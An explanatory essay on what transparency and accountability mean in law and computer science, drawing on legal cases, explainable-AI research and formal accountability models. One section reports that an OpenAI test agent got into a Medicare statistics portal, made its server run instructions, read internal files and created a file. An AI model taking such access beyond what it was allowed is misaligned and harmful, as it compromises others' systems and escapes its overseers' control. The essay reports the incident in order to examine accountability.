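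*Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) compares logs with tools that test whether a system followed a given rule. A tool that only returns "pass" or "fail" can't show whether the rule itself is harmful, whereas a log can provide evidence that it is. But few people can act on what they find. Anyone can read the certificate logs, but in practice only browser makers can punish an authority, by refusing to accept its certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt soon after browser makers stopped trusting it. Their decision protected future users but did nothing for people already harmed by the false certificates.

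### Three kinds of knowledge about a program

Researchers who study learned models usually use "transparency" to mean interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model turns an input into an output. The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides this understanding into three parts in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). She considers only what skilled people with full access to a system can know about it.

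Functional transparency means knowing the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including which data and hardware the program used.

With the written rule, the lender can easily have all three kinds of transparency, but it has to get each one separately. If the programmer typed "more than" instead of "at least", the program follows a slightly different rule from the credit department's sentence, so the sentence does not provide functional transparency. Reading the few lines of code provides structural transparency and also reveals the mistake. The program might still refuse an applicant with no recent defaults because the credit bureau's file was out of date that morning. Neither the rule nor the code would show this, so the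 lender also needs a record of the data the program received.

Larger hand-written programs can be opaque in each of these ways. Climate models accumulate patches that programmers add only to make the parts work together, and after enough of them nobody can state the rules that the whole model follows. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation on two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not noticed. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can change stored data while a correct program is running. Creel uses the telescope example to show that studying the algorithm and the code does not reveal every fault.

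The lender's learned model mainly lacks functional transparency. One algorithm adjusts the model's weights during training, and the finished weights carry out another. The lender knows the first in detail. It can also trace every step of the second, which gives it a limited kind of structural transparency. A clerk who needed ten seconds to multiply by each of the 48,200 weights would finish one application in about 134 hours, or nearly 17 working days. The clerk would then have the estimate but no general idea of what raises or lowers it. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whom Creel discusses, calls a model "simulatable" if a person can do all these calculations in a reasonable time. Creel objects that this would not be enough, because following one application through a program doesn't show how the program treats others.

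Run transparency is much easier to achieve. If the lender saves the applicant's forty items, the exact version of the weights and the output, it can reproduce the decision years later. A lender can therefore keep a complete record of its decisions without understanding them.

Creel also counts knowledge of how the training data shaped a model as run transparency. Google researchers made an image-recognition network produce pictures of the features it used to identify dumbbells. The pictures included forearms, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting the weights. Creel points out that the researchers were partly making a judgment about what belongs in the concept of a dumbbell when they treated this as a mistake, and that the network's successful identifications would probably never have revealed that it associated forearms with dumbbells.

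### Explanations produced afterwards

The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining what learned models do. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) separates three terms that researchers in the field often mix up. A model is interpretable if a reasonably skilled person can follow how it gets from input to output without further explanation. It is explainable if a tool automatically supplies an explanation with the output. A justification gives a reason why the output is good, which need not describe how the model produced it. For example, the justification for a self-driving car's stop might be that stopping was lawful and safe, which does not explain how camera images led to braking. Justification in this sense is close to what American administrative lawyers mean by reasons.

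SCHUFA's score, which adds up points for twelve criteria, is interpretable in this sense. The points explain how the score came about, because the score is their sum. For a neural network, the explanation usually comes from a second program that analyzes the network from outside.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is a well-known program of this kind. To explain why the lender's network gave an applicant an estimate of 0.07, LIME creates many fictional applicants who resemble her and runs them through the network. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving each item a fixed positive or negative effect, and reports the few items with the largest effects. The formula is meant to hold only for applicants like her.

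The network never uses such a formula, so the formula can mislead her. Suppose the network's estimate for applicants like her is 0.07 if they have both a new job and a large credit card balance, and 0.04 otherwise. If the invented applicants are spread evenly over the four combinations and all count equally, the best-fitting formula adds 0.015 for each fact. The lender might then tell her that her new job and her balance each counted against her separately. She could reasonably conclude that a large balance also raises the network's estimate for people with steady jobs, which it does not.

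Gyevnar and colleagues warn that explanations produced after a decision may distort its causes, and that different methods can give very different explanations for the same data. They consider a wrong explanation arguably worse than none. In its 2022 circular on credit refusals, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau noted that such methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must still be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

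Creel is more favourable to LIME. She accepts that it does not describe how the original system decides, but she values it as a partial form of functional transparency. A doctor can use a short list of symptoms to judge a diagnosis, whereas a trace of thousands of artificial units would be useless to her. If the list included a toe injury as a reason to predict short-sightedness, the doctor would also know that something was wrong. On this view, people can use the explanation to look for faults but should not treat it as a record of the decision.

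The counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested for CK avoids part of the problem because it shows how the network itself treats a changed application, without approximation. But it is only one fact about the network, and it doesn't show the applicant why the change mattered.

Using an interpretable model from the start would avoid the approximation. Gyevnar and colleagues think that such models are usually less accurate, while Cofone and Strandburg found that the more explainable alternative often performs nearly as well. The lender could check this for its own loans by building both models and comparing their errors.

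### Documents that accompany a model

Some computer scientists try to make models transparent by describing them instead of explaining individual outputs. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a document that records why and how someone assembled a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A datasheet for the lender's 200,000 old loans would show that the data cover only applicants the lender had accepted. Gyevnar and colleagues recommend datasheets because researchers in explainable AI have paid little attention to data, which the AI Act regulates in detail.

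In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that lists a trained model's intended uses and known limits and gives its test results separately for different groups of people. The lender's card might show that the network is wrong twice as often about applicants under 25, which a single figure for overall accuracy would hide.

The companies that build the largest AI models now publish longer documents, often called system cards. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish them with their main models. A system card covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. It typically describes tests of whether the model can help people cause serious harm and whether it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

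In the lender example's terms, a datasheet provides knowledge of construction. Model cards and system cards add samples of behaviour, usually selected by the maker. They overlap with the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, but anyone can read them. Computer scientists introduced all three as voluntary, but laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish some of the same information.

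### A mathematical definition of legal transparency

In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) try to express a legal demand mathematically. They start from the principle that legislators, operators, users and affected people should be able to see the factors that determine an algorithm's decision. They regard this as the basis of both accountability and the right to an explanation.

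To make the principle precise, they describe a problem as a function, f, that assigns the correct output to every input. The inputs are lists of real numbers representing all the factors that ought to count. An algorithm's implementation is transparent if running it on a given kind of computer does not change the function it computes, so that only those factors affect the result.

The way a digital computer represents numbers could interfere with transparency. A number such as π has infinitely many digits, so the computer works with a sequence of fractions that get closer to it. In the definition that Boche and colleagues use, the k-th fraction must lie within 2⁻ᵏ of the true value. Many sequences meet this condition, some approaching π from below and others from above. The implementation is transparent only if all of them lead to the same answer.

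The main theorem is that a transparent implementation of f exists if and only if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can compute f to any accuracy the user asks for. The central step of the proof is that if two sequences for the same input lead to different answers, at least one answer is wrong, so the machine is not computing f. Boche and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Blum-Shub-Smale machines, an idealised model of analog computing in which the machine stores and processes real numbers exactly.

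Boche and colleagues then apply the theorems to a task that medical scanners perform, reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has unknown values. One standard method, basis pursuit, looks for the image with the smallest sum of absolute values that fits the measurements within a set tolerance. Drawing on earlier results, they show that for tolerances between 0 and 1/4, no Turing machine can solve every such problem of a given size. So no transparent digital algorithm for the general task can exist, whether or not it uses a neural network. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can solve the version restricted to real numbers, but nobody knows whether such a machine can be built, because random noise would disturb its exact calculations. The model also can't compute square roots.

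Boche and colleagues describe computability as a minimum requirement for transparency, but the lender's programs show that it guarantees little. Another theorem they cite implies that a digital computer can run a trained network of the usual kind to any desired accuracy. The network's estimate therefore has a transparent implementation in the formal sense, even though nobody can say why the network gave an applicant 0.07.

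The written rule fails this definition. Suppose incomes could be any real number and an applicant earned exactly three times her repayments. A machine that received only closer and closer approximations of her income could never rule out that her income was slightly below the limit, so the rule has no transparent implementation on a Turing machine. The lender would never have this problem, because actual incomes come in whole cents, which computers can store exactly. But a definition that the network meets and the three-times rule fails does not capture what a refused applicant is missing.

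### The transparency gap

The senses of transparency differ in who is supposed to learn something, and in what they are supposed to do with it.

| Sense | Who must learn | What they learn | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-government law | Anyone who asks | What records a public body holds | To judge and take part in government |
| Right to an explanation | The affected person | How an organisation used her data in a decision | To understand and contest it |
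| Distributed systems | Nobody | Nothing, since the system hides its parts | To make the system easier to use |
| Public logs | Site owners, browser makers, anyone else | Which certificates exist | To detect false ones |
| Interpretability | Mainly developers and researchers | How a model turns inputs into outputs | To find faults, explain results and build trust |
| Model documentation | Users, other developers, the public | Design, data, limits and test results | To decide whether and how to use the model |

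Gyevnar and colleagues argue that law treats transparency as a means to other goods, such as accountability and human rights, while explainable AI treats it as an end in itself. They say researchers in the field regard transparency as a property of an algorithm and pay too little attention to the people and institutions around it. They call this difference the "transparency gap" and warn of two errors.

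One error is to mistake the narrow technical concept for the broader legal one. The lender would make this error if it attached LIME's three main factors to every refusal and considered its duties fulfilled. Applicants might still have no way to contest a decision, and nobody would have asked whether the lender should be using the network at all. Bloch-Wehba similarly criticizes individual explanations that replace public oversight.

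Legislators can also make the opposite error of expecting too much of explainable AI. They may then write detailed requirements that no method can meet, or give people explanations without the legal tools to act on them. Gyevnar and colleagues worked from the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which required the people who oversee high-risk systems to "fully understand" the systems' capacities and limitations. They considered this impossible for black-box models. The final Act only requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", so legislators corrected at least part of this error.

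To narrow the gap, Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that lawmakers and researchers define their terms and do more to explain data. They also want authorities to assess a model and its explanation tool as one system, because the tool is often an AI system too and can be wrong.

A later ruling partly supports their account. They wrote that no court had yet settled the right to an explanation, and two years later the Court of Justice settled it in CK's case. The court treated the explanation as a means, because CK needs it to contest the decision. The work of Boche and colleagues shows how the technical concept can become separated from the legal one. They begin with what legislators and affected people should be able to see, but their formal definition does not mention people.

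However, the contrast is too sharp as a description of computer science in general. Engineers built Certificate Transparency for a specific purpose, and browser makers enforce it. Creel argues that people should choose the kind of transparency that suits their task, and Hicks wants logs that can serve as evidence in court. Gyevnar and colleagues themselves mention researchers who design explanations for particular audiences. On the legal side, people who request records under FOIA don't have to say why they want them, even though Congress had a purpose in passing the Act. The contrast therefore applies to some work on explainable AI, but not to the two disciplines as a whole.

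*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) raises an objection that applies to both: people who can see a system may not know how it works or be able to govern it. Cloudflare had access to the logs and still missed twelve certificates.

The British Post Office scandal shows why it can matter who has information about a system. The Post Office held branch operators responsible for losses that appeared in Horizon, its accounting software, and prosecuted some of them. English courts presumed that computers were reliable unless someone produced evidence otherwise. Hicks recounts that the Post Office had access to a log of known errors in Horizon but did not disclose it, and that a single defendant with little money could not prove the software was faulty. The operators proved it only after they sued as a group, pooled their money and evidence, and forced the Post Office to disclose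 more about the system.

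## What does accountability mean in law?

The court that heard the branch operators' case could order the Post Office to produce documents and could rule against it. Scholars of accountability call such a body a forum, meaning the person or institution to whom someone must give an account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

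Bovens wanted a narrow definition because "accountability" had become a general term of praise. People who call a government accountable often mean only that it is fair, open or responsive. The older meaning was closer to bookkeeping. Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Today the roles are mostly reversed, and citizens demand accounts from those in power.

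### The parts of Bovens's definition

Suppose refused applicants complain about the lender's learned model, and a data protection authority investigates. The actor is the lender and cannot be the network, because an actor is always a person or an organisation. It may be hard to say who inside the company should answer, because one team chose the old loans, another trained the network and a manager set the limit of 0.05. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". The authority can avoid it by holding the company as a whole to account, while its managers may prefer to question each employee about their share.

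The authority is the forum. Courts, parliaments, auditors and professional bodies can also be forums, and Bovens includes looser ones such as the press and interest groups. The actor's obligation to a forum can be formal or informal. The lender has a legal duty to answer the authority, but only public pressure makes it answer a journalist. If the lender publishes a brochure about its model purely for marketing, it is not giving an account in Bovens's sense, because it has no obligation to publish one.

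The account must cover the actor's conduct and the reasons for it. The authority can ask why the lender chose a neural network, how it tested the network and what it did when the first complaints arrived. The lender can answer these questions even if it cannot explain why the network gave one applicant an estimate of 0.07. The authority must also be able to ask further questions, since otherwise it is only receiving a report.

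Bovens writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because some forums cannot punish anyone. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only publish their findings, yet officials often act on them. The consequences also need only be possible, so an authority that investigates the lender thoroughly and finds nothing wrong has still held it to account.

The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw called accountability a "protean" concept, one that keeps changing its shape, in *Accountability and Institutional Design* (2006). Mashaw's way of pinning it down was to ask who is accountable to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard and with what effect. The answers can differ a great deal even for one machine:

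| Mashaw's question | An investigation of the lender | A review inside the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The lender | The head of credit |
| To whom? | The data protection authority | The board |
| About what? | Its use of personal data | Losses on loans |
| By what process? | Written questions, inspections, a formal decision | Quarterly reports and meetings |
| By what standard? | The GDPR | The board's targets |
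| With what effect? | Orders and fines | A bonus or dismissal |

If a network reduced losses by using data it should never have had, the board would be pleased but the lender would be fined. A demand for "more accountability" in lending therefore means little until somebody fills in the table. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, use a similar list but also ask what the accountability is for. A forum that wants to compensate victims may need different information from one that wants to prevent future accidents, and the two may treat an actor who confesses early quite differently.

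### Responsibility, liability and blame

Responsibility often exists before anything goes wrong. The head of credit is responsible for the lender's model because looking after it is her job. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role-responsibility and distinguished it from causal responsibility, such as a storm's responsibility for a flood. Liability means that a legal rule exposes someone to a penalty or a duty to pay. Blame is a judgment that someone behaved badly, and anyone can make it without a hearing.

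Accountability, liability and blame do not require one another. A government minister may have to answer to parliament for a clerk's mistake that the minister neither made nor knew about, without owing anybody damages. Under strict liability, a firm can have to pay damages without giving any account of its conduct. Newspapers can blame a lender for years without any forum calling the lender to account.

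The distinction affects what people can expect from a maker that doesn't know how its machine behaves. Ignorance may be a good reason not to blame the maker, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the maker should pay. Nor does it excuse the maker from appearing before a forum and describing what it did to find out.

### The duty to demonstrate compliance

The GDPR gives "accountability" its own meaning. Article 5(2) uses the word for a two-part duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must comply with the data-handling principles in Article 5(1), including fairness, transparency, accuracy and security, and "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them.

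Bovens defines accountability as an actor answering a forum's questions, but Article 5(2) applies even if the authority never asks the lender anything. The lender must keep records of how it uses personal data, and it must assess the risks to applicants in writing before it starts to score them automatically.

The article also affects who has to prove what. In 2019 hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of them sued for compensation because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the theft alone did not prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures had been appropriate. This helps people who have no access to the system that harmed them. The Post Office operators had faced the reverse rule, under which courts presumed that the computer was right.

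Article 5(2) also gives the lender a reason to investigate its own model, which a duty to disclose alone does not. A lender that has never counted its refusals by district would struggle to demonstrate that it treats people fairly.

This approach is weak because the lender writes the file itself and can produce a long one without learning much. The file's quality depends on whether someone competent reads it. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities serve as the forum for this. They can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles.

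### When a decision-maker must explain itself

An account usually includes an explanation, but the law does not demand one from everybody who makes a decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017), written with a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard, examines when it does. Explaining a decision takes time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals ask this of new doctors but not of experienced ones.

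Doshi-Velez and Kortz find three conditions under which people generally think that a decision-maker owes an explanation:

1. The decision affects someone else. An investor who loses her own money need not explain her strategy, but one who loses a client's money may have to.
2. Knowing about an error would be useful, because somebody could then compensate the victim or decide better next time.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error. The decision-maker may have used irrelevant or forbidden information, or treated two similar people differently, or had a motive to decide in its own interest.

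These are matters of degree. Weaker evidence of a mistake may be enough to justify demanding an explanation when the injury is serious and a court could easily put it right.

American civil procedure has rough equivalents. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy, which covers the first two conditions. The plaintiff must then meet the burden of production by offering some evidence of wrongdoing. The defendant doesn't have to give an innocent explanation or concede the point until the plaintiff has done so.

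Beyond this outline, the law varies widely. Under strict liability, the defendant's reasons don't affect whether it must pay. American states used to require spouses who wanted a divorce to prove that one of them had done something wrong, but they began dropping that requirement in 1969, starting with California. Juries generally give no reasons for their verdicts, even when those verdicts can send people to prison.

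The content of an explanation varies less. Doshi-Velez and Kortz argue that when the law requires an explanation, people mostly want to know whether and how a particular factor affected the outcome. They may ask which factors mattered most, whether changing one would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. These questions don't require a full description of how the decision-maker thinks, so the group believed that AI systems could usually answer them, though sometimes at considerable cost. It recommended holding AI systems to the same standard as people for now.

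The third condition, a reason to suspect an error, is hard to meet for someone whom a machine has refused, because the explanation is often her only source of information about the decision. Legislators have dropped this requirement for consumer credit. Every refused American applicant can get the main reasons, and CK did not have to show that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made a mistake before she could ask about the logic of her score. One could say that legislators distrusted the system as a whole, which Doshi-Velez and Kortz accept as a ground for demanding explanations.

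### Disclosure without a forum

Suppose the lender publishes accurate figures, which anyone can download, showing that it refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants with the same income from elsewhere. If no authority has the power to question the lender about the figures, and its customers have no other lender to go to, the lender can leave the network as it is.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warn that transparency can be disconnected from power. Information leads to change only if somebody is ready and able to process it and act on it. If bad practices continue after everyone has learned about them, disclosure may mainly make people cynical. Ananny and Crawford add that transparency often leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and do something about it. Bovens also considers open records an aid to accountability, not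 a form of it, because publishing a document does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it.

Williams and colleagues point out that transparency also depends on accountability, because a duty to be transparent is only an aspiration unless someone can hold an organisation to account for breaking it. They suggest first settling which forum will judge the system and by what standard, and then deciding what information that requires. A regulator might need the lender's test results, while the applicant needs to know which facts counted against her.

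Forums seldom get all the evidence they want, but they can still reach a judgment. A judge can look at secret material in private, as the Court of Justice now requires for disputed trade secrets. When evidence is missing, a rule on the burden of proof can decide the case, so the Bulgarian agency would lose if it kept its security measures secret. A forum can also get evidence from someone else, or judge the people who ran the machine by what they knew and when they acted. This last method doesn't explain how the machine works, but it is often enough to decide whether its maker behaved properly.

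### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, without a person directing each one. This agent belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, which had asked it to research medical spending while testing an unreleased model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament, the agent lacked public models' usual safeguards and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

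For almost two months OpenAI did not know about the breach. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public reports security problems. Staff there first saw the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI's ignorance of the breach explains its silence until August, but not its silence for the four weeks after that.

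Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later in September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI was clearly the actor, but the forum was less clear. The Senate arranged a hearing for 1 October, then cancelled it. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had declined to send executives at such short notice.

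On 6 October OpenAI appeared before the Australian parliament's twelve-member joint select committee on AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised and gave two reasons for the delay in reporting the breach. The company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone, and its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff on the other side. When the committee asked why nobody had contacted ministers, Kwon conceded that the company should have. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

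The hearing had most of what Bovens's definition requires, since OpenAI explained its conduct, members questioned it, and the chair passed judgment. But Kwon's reasons were about what people at OpenAI had done after they found the breach. The company had addressed the agent's own conduct in September, when it said that its models "took actions we did not intend". That statement describes what the company intended, but doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

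The government had meanwhile ordered a review. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) show that it mainly examined the government's own preparedness and response, and whether existing laws and penalties were adequate, so it was not really a second forum for OpenAI. Services Australia, which had left the email unread for a day and a half, was one of the agencies that helped conduct it.

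| Body | What it examined | What it could do | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint select committee on AI | OpenAI's account of the breach and the delay | Criticise and recommend | An apology and new promises |
| Government review | The government's response and the state of the law | Recommend | The government accepted 18 recommendations but did not publish the full report |
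| Australian Federal Police | Nothing | Investigate possible crimes | No investigation |

The committee had to work with an incomplete record. When Martin (2026) examined the affair in late September in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the logs of what the agent did. Archived copies of the website showed that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may have only followed the site's directions, and some security researchers doubted that this was a hack.

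OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which came out later, makes that reading hard to maintain. In it, OpenAI said that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. Services Australia's own security team confirmed the weakness. The email is the company's summary, not the log itself, but the committee could judge the delay without settling the question because the dates were not in dispute.

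The consequences so far have been mild. In September ministers raised the possibility of a crime, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that officials would consider whether to involve the police. The police later told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI has had bad publicity and has changed its procedures. Kwon told the committee that the company now notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident, and that it had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. These consequences are enough for Bovens, who counts informal ones, but they would not meet a stricter definition of accountability that required a sanction.

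Most of what followed concerns future cases. In November the government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". As described, the offence would depend on what the company did to prevent harm, so it could apply to a developer that had not foreseen what its model would do.

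None of this was law by early December. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting requirements, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. Until then, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, AI companies decide for themselves whether to report such a breach. Both said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon agreed with the committee that Services Australia might never have discovered the June breach without OpenAI's email. The planned rules are expected to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, so that the regulator hears about more breaches.

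## What does accountability mean in computer science?

Computer scientists mostly came to accountability through security, where the people held accountable are a system's users. Security engineers had long relied on preventive measures such as passwords and firewalls, which work badly when a computer can't tell in advance whether an action is forbidden. *Accountability in Computing* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who urgently needs the records of another practice's patient. Refusing her may harm the patient, but admitting every doctor who asks would leave nobody's records private. The system can instead let her in and log what she does. Auditors later review the log, and a doctor who had no emergency faces legal and professional penalties.

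### From prevention to punishment

In 2005 the computer scientist Butler Lampson defined accountability as the ability to hold a person, organisation or other entity "responsible for its actions". In 2008 Daniel Weitzner and colleagues argued that designers should provide for accountability as well as prevention, so that it is possible to find out, afterwards if necessary, whether someone broke a rule, and to punish whoever did.

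Copyright shows a drawback of prevention. Publishers have always sold printed books without locks and sued people who copied them on a large scale. When books and films became digital, distributors added software that restricts copying. The software can't distinguish a pirate from a teacher copying a page, which the law may allow, so it restricts both.

Lampson's wording resembles a definition by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, except that they wrote of a right to judge and sanction others, while he wrote of an ability. Feigenbaum and colleagues think the difference may reflect the two disciplines, since an engineer has little interest in a right that nobody can technically exercise. In practice, both the right and the ability are necessary. A data protection authority may have the right to examine the lender's decisions, but it can't if the lender kept no records.

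Computer scientists and lawyers also tend to differ over who should be accountable. In most security research, the accountable party is a participant in the system, such as a doctor, and the system's maker provides the means of catching her if she breaks the rules. Lawyers who call for accountable algorithms usually want the maker or operator to answer for what the algorithm does.

### Verdicts on who misbehaved

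Some systems require everyone to trust an organisation, such as the authority that counts the votes in an online election. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition of accountability for such cases and applied it to protocols for voting, auctions and signing contracts. A protocol is a set of rules for who sends which message to whom, and when. If something goes wrong, the system has to produce a verdict. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, describe these verdicts as logical formulas made up of statements that particular participants were dishonest, such as "the vote server cheated, or both counting offices did".

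Kuesters and colleagues proved that verifiability can be understood as a restricted form of accountability. Roughly, verifiability lets voters check whether an election result is right, and with accountability they can also tell whom to blame if it is wrong. Kuesters and colleagues also found that one of the protocols they analyzed was unusable, and proposed a repair.

A verdict should never blame anyone who followed the protocol, and it should name everyone who misbehaved. The second requirement is much harder to meet. *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) points out that a web server can never rule out that two of its users are exchanging messages privately. A participant under an attacker's control may also do nothing harmful. Kuesters and colleagues therefore distinguished dishonest participants, who are able to break the rules, from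 those who actually misbehave, and used a separate policy for each application to determine whom to blame.

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, use causation instead of a separate policy. They blame a group of participants if three conditions hold:

1. A violation occurred, and everyone in the group departed from the protocol.
2. The violation would still have occurred if everybody outside the group had behaved honestly.
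3. No smaller group meets the first two conditions.

Suppose a secret can be revealed only if two keyholders act together. If both break the rules and reveal it, the verdict names them jointly, because neither could have done it alone. The verdict does not name a third keyholder who broke an unrelated rule.

Whether a system can give correct verdicts depends on what evidence its design preserves. One of their examples can be adapted to lending. A credit bureau sends an applicant's score to the lender and to an auditor, and the lender must forward its copy to the auditor. If the auditor receives 640 from one and 710 from the other, either the bureau sent two different scores or the lender altered one. The auditor sees the same thing in both cases, so no method of reaching verdicts can be right in both. If the bureau has to sign its scores digitally and the lender has to forward the signature,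 the lender can no longer alter a score unnoticed. If the auditor then receives two different scores with valid signatures, the bureau is to blame.

Künnemann and colleagues also used software to prove that a simplified version of Certificate Transparency provides this kind of accountability. The proof covers an authority that logs certificates nobody honestly registered and a log operator that gives auditors inconsistent answers. It assumes access to the authority's records of who registered each site. The later paper by Künnemann, Garg and Backes shows that when participants can break the rules independently and coordinate in private, no protocol can guarantee a verdict that identifies everyone who misbehaved, though weaker guarantees remain possible.

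Engineers can also use causation to examine a design before anything goes wrong. Severin Kacianka and Alexander Pretschner (2021) express different definitions of accountability as structural causal models, so that developers can compare the definitions and check a system against them. A structural causal model lists the factors in a system and gives an equation for how each one depends on others. In the lender's case, approval depends on the network's estimate and on the limit of 0.05, which a manager chose. The estimate depends on the applicant's forty items and the weights, and the weights depend on the old loans. To see whether the manager's choice caused a refusal, an analyst changes the limit to 0.08 and keeps everything else the same. An applicant with an estimate of 0.07 would now get the loan, so the limit affected the outcome. But a different set of old loans might also have changed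 the outcome, so the analyst cannot determine from the model alone who should answer for the refusal.

### Punishment without a judge

The 2011 model by Feigenbaum and colleagues allows for accountability without a verdict, and even without anyone learning who broke the rules. In the model, a trace is an ordered record of the events in a system, and each event belongs to the participant who caused it. A trace that cannot continue is an outcome. Every participant has a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how good it is for her. If a trace is unfinished, the model uses her average utility over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If nobody knows the probabilities, it uses only the most typical outcomes.

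A violation is an event that breaks the system's policy, and no later event can undo it. The model calls a violation automatically punished if

average utility after the violation < average utility without it.

Feigenbaum and colleagues use an example from economics, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the policy is that people must bid what the item is worth to them, and a painting is worth €100 to one bidder. If she bids €120 and her rival bids €110, she pays €110 and loses €10. If she bids €80 and her rival bids €90, she misses a painting she could have bought for €90. False bids can only hurt her, even though the auctioneer never finds out that she broke the policy.

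Punishment is mediated if a later event, such as a fine, causes the violator's loss. In the model, the fact that she committed a violation must have caused the fine, and the fine must leave her worse off than if the violation and all its effects had never happened. This comparison holds unrelated events fixed, so a fine still punishes a thief who won the lottery before her trial, even if she remains rich. If a thief's house burns down for unrelated reasons, the fire is not a punishment, because her violation did not cause it.

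The general definition of accountability is looser than either of these. A participant is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever she violates it, there is a nonzero chance that she is, or could be, punished. If police ignore minor crimes to protect a larger investigation, the people who commit those crimes are still accountable, because the police could have arrested them.

In this example with invented numbers, an employee of the lender can sell a customer's file. She gains 10 from the sale, loses 40 if she is caught, and gets 0 if she does nothing. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, selling the file brings her 10 − 0.2 × 40 = +2 on average. With a 30 per cent chance, it brings her 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2. She breaks even at a 25 per cent chance.

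| Chance of being caught | Average result of selling | Automatically punished? | Punished if caught? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the lender catches her, she ends up with 10 − 40 = −30, which is worse than 0, so the penalty counts as mediated punishment in every row. She is accountable in every row because she always runs some risk. Yet in the first two rows, she still does well on average by breaking the rule. In the third row, the violation counts as automatically punished even though a person has to catch her, because the definition depends only on averages. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that requiring only a chance of punishment barely above zero may be too weak, and they leave open whether the threshold should be higher, such as one half.

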